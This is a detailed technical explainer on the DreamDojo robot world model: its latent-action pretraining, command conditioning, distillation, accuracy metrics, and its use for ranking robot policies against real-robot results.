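Gao and colleagues trained the latent action model, which has 700 million parameters, separately for 400,000 steps on the human video plus recordings from four kinds of robot. They skipped up to three frames at random during training so that the model would cover both slow and fast movements. When they grouped pairs of frames with similar vectors, they found people and robots making the same movement in different surroundings.

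After this training, the encoder can label any video with latent actions. During pretraining, DreamDojo receives the starting image and the latent actions and learns to predict the rest of the clip. The actions are fed in the same way as the noise level t. A small network converts them into a vector, which every layer of the generator uses to scale and shift its internal values. Nvidia had compared this method with two others for robot commands and found that it gave the best predictions.

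Gao and colleagues initially set the last layer of the small network to zero, so the actions had no effect at first and the generator behaved as before. They also tried pretraining without actions, but pretraining with latent actions came closer to the results from measured hand poses.

### What else the 32 numbers contain

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the vector to contain only information about the action, so anything else that helps predict the next frame may also go into it. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined DreamDojo's encoder for this problem.

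They first gave it the same frame twice. Since nothing had changed, the vector should have been close to zero, but the median response was 0.527, compared with 0.043 after they retrained the encoder. Small artificial shifts of the image, like those from a moving camera, also produced large responses. In another test, two different actions in the same video had more similar vectors, on average, than the same kind of action in two different videos, so the surroundings influenced the vector more than they should have.

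The response to camera shifts is harder to judge. In first-person video, the whole image moves whenever the person turns their head, and a network without that information would have to guess the movement. *OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts changes caused by the camera as part of the action. That information is a nuisance later, when the commands come from a robot whose arm moves while its camera stays still.

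The fault may carry over to the robot. After post-training, DreamDojo's robot kept moving when Wei and colleagues replaced its commands with zeros. They changed the latent action model so that errors on hands and objects counted for more, vectors for similar actions moved closer together, and unchanged frames gave a vector near zero. The resulting simulator followed robot commands more accurately. Retraining the encoder on one hour of video gave about 80 percent of the improvement they got from 1,000 hours.

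However, the simulator followed motion slightly better when Wei and colleagues left out the part of their method that suppressed camera shifts, so a cleaner vector did not help in every respect.

Latent actions can work as intended in other models. In *DreamX* (2026), setting them to zero largely stopped the motion and left the scene almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues don't use a bottleneck, because they argue that a tight one loses fine detail and a loose one lets in information about the scene. They start from V-JEPA 2, a network already trained on a large amount of video. They cut the moving part out of two frames, paste it onto another background, and train the network to give the original and edited frames similar vectors. They also train it to give different moments of the same video different vectors. The resulting vectors contained more information about the action than earlier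 latent actions did and no more about the scene. The cutting and pasting works only when the camera is still, so for first-person video they change the colours instead.

### Stage two: one robot's commands

A robot can't use the latent actions directly, because its software issues joint commands. For post-training, Gao and colleagues replace the latent actions with the target robot's recorded commands. They reset the first layer of the small action network because the new inputs have a different size and meaning. Then they train all of DreamDojo's weights together.

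Fan's split between a stage for how the world behaves and a stage for how the robot moves is therefore only approximate. Post-training can also change what the network learned from people, and Gao and colleagues list how best to preserve that knowledge as an open question.

A recorded command gives the absolute position of each joint, but DreamDojo receives each position relative to where the joint was at the start of the current group of four commands. If an elbow is at 40 degrees and the next commands are 41, 42, 43 and 44, the network receives 1, 2, 3 and 4. It would receive the same numbers for an elbow that moved from 90 to 94 degrees. Similar movements therefore produce similar numbers wherever they begin, and the network has to get the arm's actual position from the image.

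Each latent frame covers four video frames, so DreamDojo gives it only the four commands for those frames. In a simpler design, every latent frame would receive all 12 commands in the clip, including those for later frames.

Later commands can mislead the network because they often reveal how an earlier action turned out. Suppose that in the recordings a robot lifts its arm only after it has grasped a pear. A network with access to the whole sequence could learn that a coming lift means a successful grasp. If a policy then missed the pear but lifted its arm anyway, the network might put the pear in the gripper, even though the lift comes too late to affect the grasp. Feeding the commands in groups gave a larger improvement than any other change Gao and colleagues tested at this stage.

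In the full version of DreamDojo, a later command can still affect an earlier frame indirectly. Its latent frames exchange information in both directions through attention, the operation by which a transformer combines different parts of its input. The command can therefore affect a later frame, which then affects the earlier one. Only the faster copy from stage three prevents this.

In both pretraining and post-training, Gao and colleagues add a second loss to flow matching. Flow matching scores each latent frame separately, while the temporal consistency loss scores the change from one frame to the next:

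L_temporal = E Σᵢ ‖(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) − (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ)‖²

Here zᵢ is the network's predicted denoising velocity for latent frame i, and vᵢ is the correct velocity. The total loss is L_flow + 0.1 L_temporal.

Suppose the prediction is too high by 1 in two neighbouring frames. The flow-matching error is 1 + 1 = 2, and the temporal error is zero because the change between the frames is right. If the prediction is too high by 1 in one frame and too low by 1 in the next, the flow-matching error is still 2, but the temporal error is 4. The temporal loss therefore penalises flicker and wrong motion more heavily than a steady error in brightness or position. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it made almost no difference on ordinary demonstrations and helped somewhat on actions missing from the robot recordings.

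### Stage three: a faster copy

After stage two, DreamDojo can simulate the robot, but not in real time. It needs 35 denoising steps for each stretch of video, and it has to generate all 12 new frames together because frames depend on later frames as well as earlier ones.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate this slower teacher. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, but it uses four denoising steps and causal attention, which lets a frame draw on earlier frames but not later ones. It can therefore generate four video frames at a time and output them before it receives the next commands.

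In a warm-up phase, the teacher generates 10,000 examples by removing noise in its usual small steps. The student learns to jump from a noisy mixture straight to the teacher's finished result:

L_warmup = E ‖G_student(xₜ, t) − x₀‖²

where x₀ is that result. The earlier frames that the student works from also come from the teacher at this point, a method that researchers call teacher forcing.

In use, the student has to continue from its own frames. If it draws a gripper slightly out of place, the next frames start from that mistake and may add to it. A student trained only on the teacher's cleaner frames has not been trained to correct such errors. Gao and colleagues therefore use a method called Self Forcing for the rest of the distillation, in which the student generates a video from its own earlier output and training corrects the result.

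Such a video has no single correct version to compare it with, so this phase compares probabilities. One diffusion model, based on the teacher, estimates how a video should change to become more typical of the teacher's output. Another, trained on the student's videos, estimates how it should change to become more typical of the student's. The difference between the two estimates shows which way to adjust the student.

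The paper writes the loss as D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), but the gradient it uses is that of D_KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher). This second loss strongly penalises the student for producing videos that the teacher would hardly ever produce, but penalises it much less for leaving out something that the teacher produces occasionally. A rare event, such as a pear slipping from the gripper, might therefore become rarer still in the student's videos. The method generally tends to have this effect, but Gao and colleagues did not measure it in DreamDojo.

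DreamDojo prepares the student for longer runs by having it generate between 13 and 49 frames and applying the loss to the last 13. At ten frames per second, 49 frames last about five seconds, while the longest runs demonstrated last a minute.

Self Forcing does not remove every cause of decline. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites studies in which colours still shifted and images still blurred after training on the model's own output. A shortcut described in *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) may be one reason. To save memory, training treats earlier frames as fixed, so it never corrects how the network generated a frame when that frame causes errors later.

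The student works from the last 12 frames, whereas its teacher works from one, so the student can restore an object that a hand has briefly covered. Those 12 frames span 1.2 seconds at ten frames per second, and an object hidden for longer no longer appears in any of them.

### One set of commands from start to finish

Suppose a robot is about to reach for a cup, and its policy has issued 12 commands, a tenth of a second apart. The full version of DreamDojo processes them as follows.

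1. The autoencoder compresses the starting image into one latent frame of 76,800 numbers.
2. The software divides the commands into three groups of four and makes each one relative to the pose at the start of its group. The small action network converts each group into a vector.
3. Three more latent frames, filled with 230,400 random numbers, take the place of the future.
4. The generator divides all four latent frames into 4,800 small patches and predicts the velocity for each. It does this 35 times and removes some of the noise each time.
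5. The autoencoder expands the three finished latent frames into 12 images, or 1.2 seconds of video.

The last image then becomes the starting image for the next 12 commands. An 80-second attempt at packing fruit takes 67 such rounds.

The student processes four commands at a time and runs the generator once per image, compared with about three times per image for the teacher. When a person steers the simulated robot live, the student can't draw the first of four images until it has all four commands. This wait delays the picture by up to 0.4 seconds, not counting computation time.

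### The hardware

Gao and colleagues trained on Nvidia's H100 chips throughout.

| Stage | Steps | Clips per step | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human video | 140,000 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Post-training on one robot | 50,000 | 512 | 128 |
| Distillation, warm-up | 10,000 | 256 | 64 |
| Distillation, on the student's own output | 3,000 | 64 | 64 |

Pretraining thus processed 143 million clips, counting repeats, and post-training another 26 million. The amount of computing that post-training takes matters most to other laboratories, which have to repeat this stage for each new kind of robot.

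Later work suggests that much less computing may be enough. Wei and colleagues adapted LTX-2.3, a general video generator with 22 billion parameters, using eight of Nvidia's H200 chips for the latent-action stage and seven for the robot stage. They used 3.2 percent as many training clips as the larger DreamDojo model and got predictions of similar quality on AgiBot recordings. Their latent action model started as a copy of DreamDojo's, so the comparison leaves out the computing used to train the original. It also covers only a robot and a dataset that they had trained on, whereas Gao and colleagues collected so much human video mainly to help with objects and places missing from the robot recordings.

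## How accurate are DreamDojo's predictions?

Gao and colleagues tested DreamDojo against recordings of a real robot. They gave it the first image of each recording and the commands the robot had carried out, then compared the predicted video with the recording. Training on human video improved the predictions only slightly by the usual scores, but people who watched the predicted videos saw a clearer improvement.

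### Scoring a predicted video

The main score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, measures how far the predicted colour values are from the real ones. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the formula is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. PSNR is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Turning the formula round gives a typical error of 10^(−PSNR/20). At 21 dB, colour values are typically off by about 9 percent of their full range, and at 13 dB by about 22 percent.

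Two other scores come closer to how people judge similarity between images. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. It equals 0 for identical images, so lower is better.

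All three scores average over the whole picture, but a few pixels can show whether a grasp held. Suppose a real fingertip touches a pear, but the prediction shows a failed grasp, with a gap of 100 pixels between them, each wrong by half the colour range. If the rest of the 640 by 480 image is perfect, it scores about 41 dB. An image with every object in the right place but uniformly too bright by 9 percent of the colour range scores only 21 dB, even though the extra brightness makes no difference to the task. The failed grasp lowers the score more later in the video, once the hand lifts and leaves the pear behind, but even then most of the picture is table and wall.

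A higher PSNR can even come with worse predictions, as Hong, Ren and colleagues (2026) found with DreamDojo in *ACWM-RM*. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for high PSNR and low LPIPS. On tasks it had not trained on, PSNR rose from 23.13 to 24.20 dB, but a score for how closely the robot's path across the image matched the real one fell from 14.84 to 14.05. The videos' average rating for physical consistency, as judged by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell from 4.00 to 3.84 out of 5, though that drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A different reward that Hong and colleagues designed improved both image similarity and how closely the predicted motion followed the commands.

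A more direct test of whether DreamDojo follows commands would use another network to infer the robot's commands from the video, then compare them with the commands DreamDojo received. Hong and colleagues tried four such networks. On real video, the best one distinguished the true commands from altered ones 86 percent of the time. It identified which of two generated videos followed the commands better only 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These networks were trained on real robots, whose arms don't bend out of shape or pass through objects.

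### Six test sets

Gao and colleagues built their test sets with the Fourier GR-1 humanoid in situations missing from its training recordings. In three of the sets, In-lab Eval, EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval, the robot handles objects like those in the human video collections the sets are named after. In a fourth, Counterfactual Eval, it does things that robot demonstrations rarely include, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing it.

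For most of these tests, DreamDojo generated 100 videos, each 49 frames or about five seconds long. Within each video, it continued several times from the last image it had generated, so small errors could grow.

The remaining two sets contain 25 scenes each, taken from EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval, with backgrounds changed by an image-editing model. There were no recordings of a robot acting in these altered scenes to compare the predictions with, so Gao and colleagues asked people to judge the videos instead.

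The objects in the first three sets were absent from the robot data but not new to DreamDojo, because the researchers had tried to match objects in the human videos. The tests therefore measure how well DreamDojo applies what it learned from videos of people to a robot. They are less informative about objects that appear in neither kind of recording.

### What the human video added

The table gives PSNR in decibels on the four sets that have real recordings. The first four rows come from shorter training runs, which Gao and colleagues used to compare collections of human video.

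| Version | In-lab | EgoDex | DreamDojo-HV | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human video | 20.58 | 19.95 | 18.27 | 20.47 |
| In-lab video (55 hours) | 20.91 | 20.27 | 18.62 | 20.76 |
| In-lab and EgoDex video (884 hours) | 20.97 | 20.33 | 18.71 | 20.80 |
| All three collections (44,711 hours) | 21.02 | 20.41 | 18.72 | 20.85 |
| Final model, 2 billion parameters | 21.11 | 20.41 | 18.81 | 20.91 |
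| Final model, 14 billion parameters | 21.41 | 20.53 | 18.92 | 21.09 |
| Fast copy of the 2-billion model | 20.73 | 19.31 | 18.20 | 19.89 |

On In-lab Eval, 55 hours of human video raised PSNR from 20.58 to 20.91 dB, which means the typical colour error fell from 9.4 to 9.0 percent of the full range. Few people would notice that difference in a single image.

Those first 55 hours of human video produced 68 to 77 percent of the improvement from all three collections combined, depending on the test set. The other 44,656 hours produced the rest. This is true even on DreamDojo-HV Eval, which imitates scenes from the largest collection. The short runs may understate the benefit of a large collection, because each had only 50,000 steps of pretraining. The final model with 2 billion parameters had 140,000, but its scores are at most 0.1 dB higher.

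On the other two scores, SSIM and LPIPS, the final 2-billion-parameter model matches or does worse than the version without human video on all four test sets. The two versions also differed in how long they trained on the robot's recordings, so human video is not the only possible cause. The 14-billion-parameter model has better LPIPS scores than both on every set.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether latent actions, the substitute commands inferred from the footage, improved predictions. After pretraining on In-lab video, the model scored 20.80 dB on In-lab Eval without actions, 20.91 with latent actions, and 20.96 with hand movements measured by gloves and trackers. After pretraining on EgoDex video, the corresponding scores on EgoDex Eval were 19.92, 20.34 and 20.47, so pretraining without actions was no better there than no pretraining. Compared with no pretraining, latent actions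 gave 88 percent of the improvement that measured actions did in the first test and 75 percent in the second, and they need no special equipment.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret, and the tables in the DreamDojo paper have no margins of error. When Hong and colleagues generated DreamDojo's videos five times for a different set of recordings, the average PSNR varied by about 0.06 dB. A gap of 0.05 dB on one test set, such as the one between latent and measured actions on In-lab Eval, could therefore easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.3 or 0.4 dB that recurs on four test sets.

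Changing how the network receives the robot's commands improved accuracy more than adding human video did. In a separate experiment without human video, Gao and colleagues added their design changes to a plain version one at a time. On ordinary GR-1 demonstrations, PSNR rose from 16.20 to 16.52 dB when each command was relative to the robot's recent pose, then to 17.63 dB when each latent frame received only its own group of four commands. The temporal consistency loss added almost nothing. On Counterfactual Eval, PSNR started at 19.45 dB and rose to 19.48, 20.78 and 20.98 dB with the same three changes. Grouping the commands improved PSNR by 1.1 dB on the first set and 1.3 dB on the second, roughly three times as much as human video did in the earlier comparison.

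PSNR can rank two models on the same videos, but it depends too heavily on how much of the picture moves to show which of two test sets a model handles better. These figures therefore don't mean that DreamDojo predicts unusual actions better than ordinary ones.

### What people saw

For the scenes with altered backgrounds, 12 volunteers watched pairs of generated videos next to the original recording. They judged physics by whether objects persisted, kept their shape and moved as the contact required. They also chose the video in which the robot followed its commands more closely, with the option of calling that comparison a tie.

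Volunteers preferred the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo to Cosmos-Predict2.5, the video generator it is based on, in 73.5 percent of comparisons for physics and 72.6 percent for following commands. The Cosmos model had also trained on the robot's recordings, but not on the human video. For the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo, the figures were 62.5 and 63.5 percent. The volunteers preferred the larger DreamDojo's physics to the smaller one's in 72.5 percent of comparisons.

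A preference of 73.5 percent sounds much more impressive than the larger model's lead of about 0.6 dB on EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval, but both may be right. A cup that melts into the table occupies few pixels, so it has little effect on the dB score, but a viewer notices it at once. The preference test used only 50 scenes, so its margin of error could be as much as 13 percentage points, which would leave the smaller DreamDojo model's lead over Cosmos-Predict2.5 in doubt. Gao and colleagues also don't specify the size of the Cosmos model in these comparisons. If it had 2 billion parameters, the result for the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo reflects its greater size as well as its training on human video.

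The percentages also show only which of two videos looked better, and both videos could be wrong about whether the robot picked up the cup.

### A minute of video

In the longest test, DreamDojo generated 600 frames, or one minute, of video of the GR-1 carrying out tasks with several stages. The slow teacher model scored 14.09 dB, which corresponds to a typical colour error of about 20 percent of the full range. The student, a faster copy trained to imitate the teacher, scored 13.15 dB, or about 22 percent. The teacher takes three minutes and 41 seconds to generate the video at 2.72 frames per second on one H100 chip, while the student takes 56 seconds at 10.81 frames per second.

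Gao and colleagues give a slightly higher speed of 10.93 frames per second in their abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference. Their new title there calls DreamDojo "A Real-Time Robot World Model". The robot recordings run at about ten frames a second, so the student only just keeps up with real time. A person could steer a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid live with a virtual-reality controller, using a desktop computer with a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

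Speeding up the model makes it less accurate, as the last row of the table shows. On three of the four test sets, the fast copy scores lower than even the slow model trained without human video. Human video still helps the fast copy, which scores 0.1 to 0.4 dB lower without it.

Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that people can interact with the student for over a minute "without degradation", but in the caption to the results they mention "minor degradation". The one-minute videos in the paper support a weaker version of the claim, that the robot stays recognisable and keeps responding to commands. Video from earlier generators often became blurred.

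An error of 22 percent shows that the predicted minute differs a good deal from the real one. Some of that difference may be harmless. If a pear rolls slightly left instead of right, every later image differs from the recording, even if the predicted events are plausible. PSNR can't distinguish this kind of divergence from an implausible prediction. Gao and colleagues don't report the score for repeating the starting image for a minute, which would be a useful baseline.

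Researchers have no common definition of stability either. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares 200 papers on world models with what conventional simulators can do. Developers report that their models stay consistent for 40 seconds or for minutes, but they use different standards, so their claims aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether a model gives the same result when it is rerun with the same commands.

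Memory is a separate problem from image quality, because the picture can stay sharp after the model has lost information about the scene. The student works from only the last 1.2 seconds of video. If the robot puts a cup in a drawer and closes it for two seconds, that video no longer includes the cup, so whatever the student shows when the drawer opens again is a guess.

### Fast movements, small failures and what a camera misses

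Gao and colleagues report that DreamDojo has trouble with slapping and fast waving. This is probably because robot recordings contain few such actions, and because a slap that lasts a fifth of a second takes up only two frames at ten frames a second. Counterfactual Eval includes unusual actions such as patting a toy, which is much gentler than slapping.

DreamDojo also predicts too few subtle failures. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations by skilled operators, so the network was trained on many firm grasps and few in which the fingers close a centimetre too high and the object slides out. Gao and colleagues suggest training on recordings of policies controlling robots, since policies make mistakes that skilled operators avoid.

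DreamDojo simulates only one camera view, but many robots carry a second camera on the wrist because the hand often blocks the main camera's view of a grasp. To simulate both views, DreamDojo would have to generate two videos that show objects in consistent positions.

More cameras would not supply data on force or touch. Wang and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to tell from ordinary colour images whether a fingertip is pressing with 3.2 or 4.1 newtons. That difference might determine whether a plastic cup buckles, and a robot with pressure sensors in its fingers would react to it before anything visible happened. A policy that uses such sensors can't run in DreamDojo as it stands, because DreamDojo produces no pressure readings. One model in the survey, ChronoDreamer, does predict contact force, which its developers explicitly trained it to do.

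Collecting more human video won't fill this gap by itself. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) argues that videos show what someone is trying to do and how objects move, but rarely come with force signals, robot commands or a measure of success. DreamDojo uses latent actions in place of the missing commands, but it has no comparable substitute for force.

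Unlike a physics engine, DreamDojo also provides no direct access to the simulation's underlying state, so a person or another program has to judge from the video where objects are and whether the task has succeeded. This is normal for learned simulators. Of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues checked, only six let a user look up the state or physical properties of named objects while the simulation runs.

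### How DreamDojo compares with a later model

By late October 2026, RynnWorld-Latent, a learned simulator from Alibaba that also uses latent actions, had better scores than the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo on DreamDojo's own tests (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It scored 21.42 dB to DreamDojo's 21.41 on In-lab Eval, 20.89 to 20.53 on EgoDex Eval, and 19.22 to 18.92 on DreamDojo-HV Eval. Its SSIM and LPIPS values were also better on all three.

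RynnWorld-Latent reached these scores with 6,190 hours of pretraining video, about a seventh of DreamDojo's total. Most of that video shows real robots, a fifth shows people, and 18 percent comes from conventional simulators, so the model learned partly from the output of physics engines. That makes it a less pure case of simulation without an engine than DreamDojo, whose added video all came from real people.

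The comparison doesn't show which difference helped, because the two systems differ in almost everything. Zhao and colleagues started from Cosmos 3, a newer Nvidia video model, and took DreamDojo's scores from the earlier paper. Their tests on their own robots agree with one of DreamDojo's findings. On a stationary two-armed robot, matching each action to its own part of the video added 0.72 dB, more than the 0.54 dB from pretraining with latent actions.

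RynnWorld-Latent scored 21.86 dB on the stationary robot but only 15.96 dB on the wheeled one, whose movement can change the entire picture. Zhao and colleagues caution that image scores don't measure physical correctness or show whether an error came from the timing of a contact or the motion of the camera.

### Does a useful simulator have to obey physics?

Only 34 of the 200 papers in the survey treat physics as a main contribution. A model can behave plausibly without special work on physics, but Wang and colleagues argue that networks trained on video may learn visual shortcuts instead of physical laws. For example, a network could learn that small objects move easily without learning anything about mass, and then wrongly predict that a small lead weight would move easily.

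What-If World, a benchmark they describe, tests for such shortcuts. It uses 319 pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with one physical change, then checks whether the generated outcome changes as it should. None of the nine models tested scored above 52 percent. Scores were about 40 percent for changes to colour or size but only 14 percent for changes to properties that aren't directly visible, such as mass. DreamDojo takes no text prompts, so the scores don't apply to it directly, but it too has only the picture to work from when two identical-looking bottles differ in weight.

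The usual reply is that a simulator can be useful without exact physics. Physics engines, for example, let a firmly held pen slide slowly through a robot's fingers, yet robots trained in them can still walk up stairs. Wang and colleagues partly agree, concluding that world models can already replace conventional simulators in some settings. They cite a system in which policies' test results on generated video closely followed their results in the real environment. DreamDojo's rankings of fruit-packing policies were also close to those from the real robot.

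A physics engine's approximations are written into its equations, so an engineer who knows that the engine models contacts as soft can expect trouble with a tight grip and check for it. DreamDojo has no equations that state its approximations, so its users have to find errors by comparing its predictions with real recordings.

How much an error matters also depends on the task. If DreamDojo makes every grasp a little too secure, it may still rank two fruit-packing policies correctly, since both benefit. But if it fails to show that a light grip lets a heavy mango slip, it could rank a policy that grips lightly above one that grips firmly.

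## Can a robot policy be tested in a learned simulator?

Choosing between policies is a large part of a robot developer's work, and it is slow on hardware. 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, may get dozens of candidate versions of a policy from one round of training. Ho, Monas and colleagues report in *1X World Model* that a full test of one version in varied homes takes days to weeks, and that reliable figures require hundreds to thousands of attempts. The company therefore tests only selected versions this way. A simulator that ranked the versions correctly would save much of that work, even if its predictions were wrong in other respects.

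### Acting on generated images

Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of DreamDojo's video using commands recorded from a real robot, so a wrong image had no effect on the commands that followed. In a policy test, the commands depend on the images, which engineers call a closed loop. The test starts from one photograph of a real scene. The policy uses it to issue a short series of commands, the simulator generates the images that would follow, and the policy chooses its next commands based on the latest of them.

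The simulator's errors can change the outcome of a test. If it wrongly moves a pear two centimetres to the left, the policy reaches for it there, and the simulator may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would have missed.

Many policies also need the robot's joint angles, which aren't in the video. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the policy's velocity commands. The calculated angles therefore always follow the policy's commands, even if a real arm would hit the edge of the table and stop.

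A person or an AI model then has to judge the result from the video. Gao and colleagues used people. *WorldGym* (2025), an earlier test of policies in generated video, used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

Jeon and colleagues had one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, score each rollout from 0 to 5. A policy gets partial credit if it reaches the right object but the simulator then makes the object disappear or fall apart, so the policy isn't fully penalized for the simulator's mistake. In about 100 rollouts that people also scored, GPT-4o's average score was about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes awarded success when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

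### DreamDojo's fruit-packing test

Gao and colleagues trained a variant of GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia policy, to pack fruit with an AgiBot robot. They post-trained the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo on the recordings used to train the policy. The policy used one camera and no joint readings, to match DreamDojo's output. They saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at different points in training and compared how they performed on the robot and in DreamDojo.

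For each of the 20 arrangements of pears, mangoes, bananas and starfruit, a checkpoint made one 80-second attempt on the real robot and another in DreamDojo, starting from the same image. People scored both by the same rules. Each fruit in the bag counted for 20 percent, so five was a complete success. A checkpoint's success rate was its average score over the 20 arrangements.

The real and simulated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.995 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.003. Both figures are close to perfect, but neither measures how close the simulated rates were to the real ones.

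### What the two measures leave out

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line when simulated success is plotted against real success. With xᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ for its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

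Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced MMRV to measure mistakes in ranking. For each policy, it takes the worst mistake that involves that policy, then averages over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Swapping two almost equally good policies therefore adds little to the score, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

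Suppose two simulators test the same four policies.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Pearson r | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

Simulator 2 reverses the order of B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. B and C therefore each have a violation of 0.10, while A and D have none, so the average is 0.05. Simulator 1 has perfect scores on both measures, but every success rate it predicts is 30 points too high. A developer who trusted it would expect policy D to succeed in seven out of ten attempts, when it actually succeeds in four.

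Gao and colleagues acknowledge that success rates in DreamDojo are often too high because it generates too few subtle failures. Once the better policies approach 100 percent in the simulator, it also can't rank them reliably, although their real success rates may still be far apart.

A simulator's results can also correlate highly with real results even when it ranks the best policies wrongly. Suppose four policies succeed in 5, 50, 52 and 54 percent of real attempts, and a simulator gives them 10, 60, 58 and 56 percent. It reverses the order of the best three, but r is still 0.99, because the first policy is so much worse than the others that it largely determines the correlation. MMRV is only 0.025, because the real success rates of the best three differ by at most 4 points.

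### How much one task can show

DreamDojo's MMRV of 0.003 means that any checkpoints it misordered had nearly equal real success rates. The correlation of 0.995 is harder to accept because it is higher than so few attempts would normally produce. Each success rate is based on at most 100 fruits. If success on each fruit were an independent coin toss, chance alone would typically shift the rate by about 5 percentage points.

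Suppose the checkpoints' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the real and simulated results each had chance errors of about 5 points. Even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only about 20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94. Starting the real and simulated attempts from the same arrangement removes some of the chance variation, so a correlation of 0.995 is not suspicious, but a repeat of the experiment might well give a lower one.

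The checkpoints also came from training a single policy. An early checkpoint might wave its gripper near a pear that a later one picks up, and a simulator can show that difference without modelling friction or weight correctly. Ranking two finished policies is harder if both reach the pear but one grips it slightly too high. The fruit-packing test also gives little information about unfamiliar objects, because the policy and DreamDojo had learned from the same recordings.

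A common shortcut for choosing a checkpoint works poorly. Li and colleagues ranked six policies, without running them, by how closely their commands matched those in demonstrations the policies had not trained on. The correlation with real success was only 0.31.

### Different policies and unfamiliar scenes

The RoboWorld experiment used policies that differed in more than training time. Jeon and colleagues took eight policies from RoboArena, a large comparison of policies on real robot arms, and ran them in their own learned simulator, starting from the first camera images of RoboArena episodes. The 4,186 simulated rollouts lasted up to 30 seconds each. The policies' average scores in the simulator had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the two rankings, was 0.970.

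These results depend somewhat on the judge. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o, the Pearson correlation was 0.944. When GPT-4o scored only success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. With eight policies, that drop is equivalent to only about two swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

Jeon and colleagues then used an image editor to move the starting scenes into places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that such tests could precede deployment to places of this kind. However, nobody ran the real robots in a mine, so the experiment shows only that the simulator's ranking hardly changes with the scenery. The real ranking might still change, for instance because of dust on the camera or poor light.

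Google DeepMind had checked altered scenes against reality two months before DreamDojo's release. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to a two-armed robot and had it generate four camera views together. They first compared eight checkpoints of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in Spanish. People scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the checkpoints accurately, but its success rates were too low. DreamDojo's are often too high, so users can't apply one standard correction to all learned simulators.

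For the altered scenes, an image editor added a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys as distractions, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Choromanski and colleagues then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For their best checkpoint, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Checkpoints were harder to compare on the unfamiliar objects because every checkpoint did badly.

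The videos also showed why the policy failed. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, an object from its training data. A developer can respond by collecting demonstrations with more kinds of objects, but would not have known to do so from the success rate alone.

### A weaker result from DreamFAR

Learned simulators don't always match the real robot so closely. *DreamFAR* (2026), from a group that includes Amazon researchers, describes a simulator trained on robot recordings without general internet video. Its developers tested an early and a late checkpoint of π0, a widely used policy, on three tasks: putting plates in a bin, throwing bottles in a bin and folding a T-shirt. They ran 32 attempts for each checkpoint and task, both on the robot and in the simulator, and people scored how much of the task each attempt completed.

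Across the six combinations of checkpoint and task, the correlation between simulated and real progress was 0.71. With only six points, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 11 percent of the time even if the two were unrelated. DreamFAR ranked the two checkpoints correctly on two of the three tasks, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. It also overestimated progress. In one T-shirt attempt, the simulated robot reached every stage of the fold 5 to 10 seconds before the real one.

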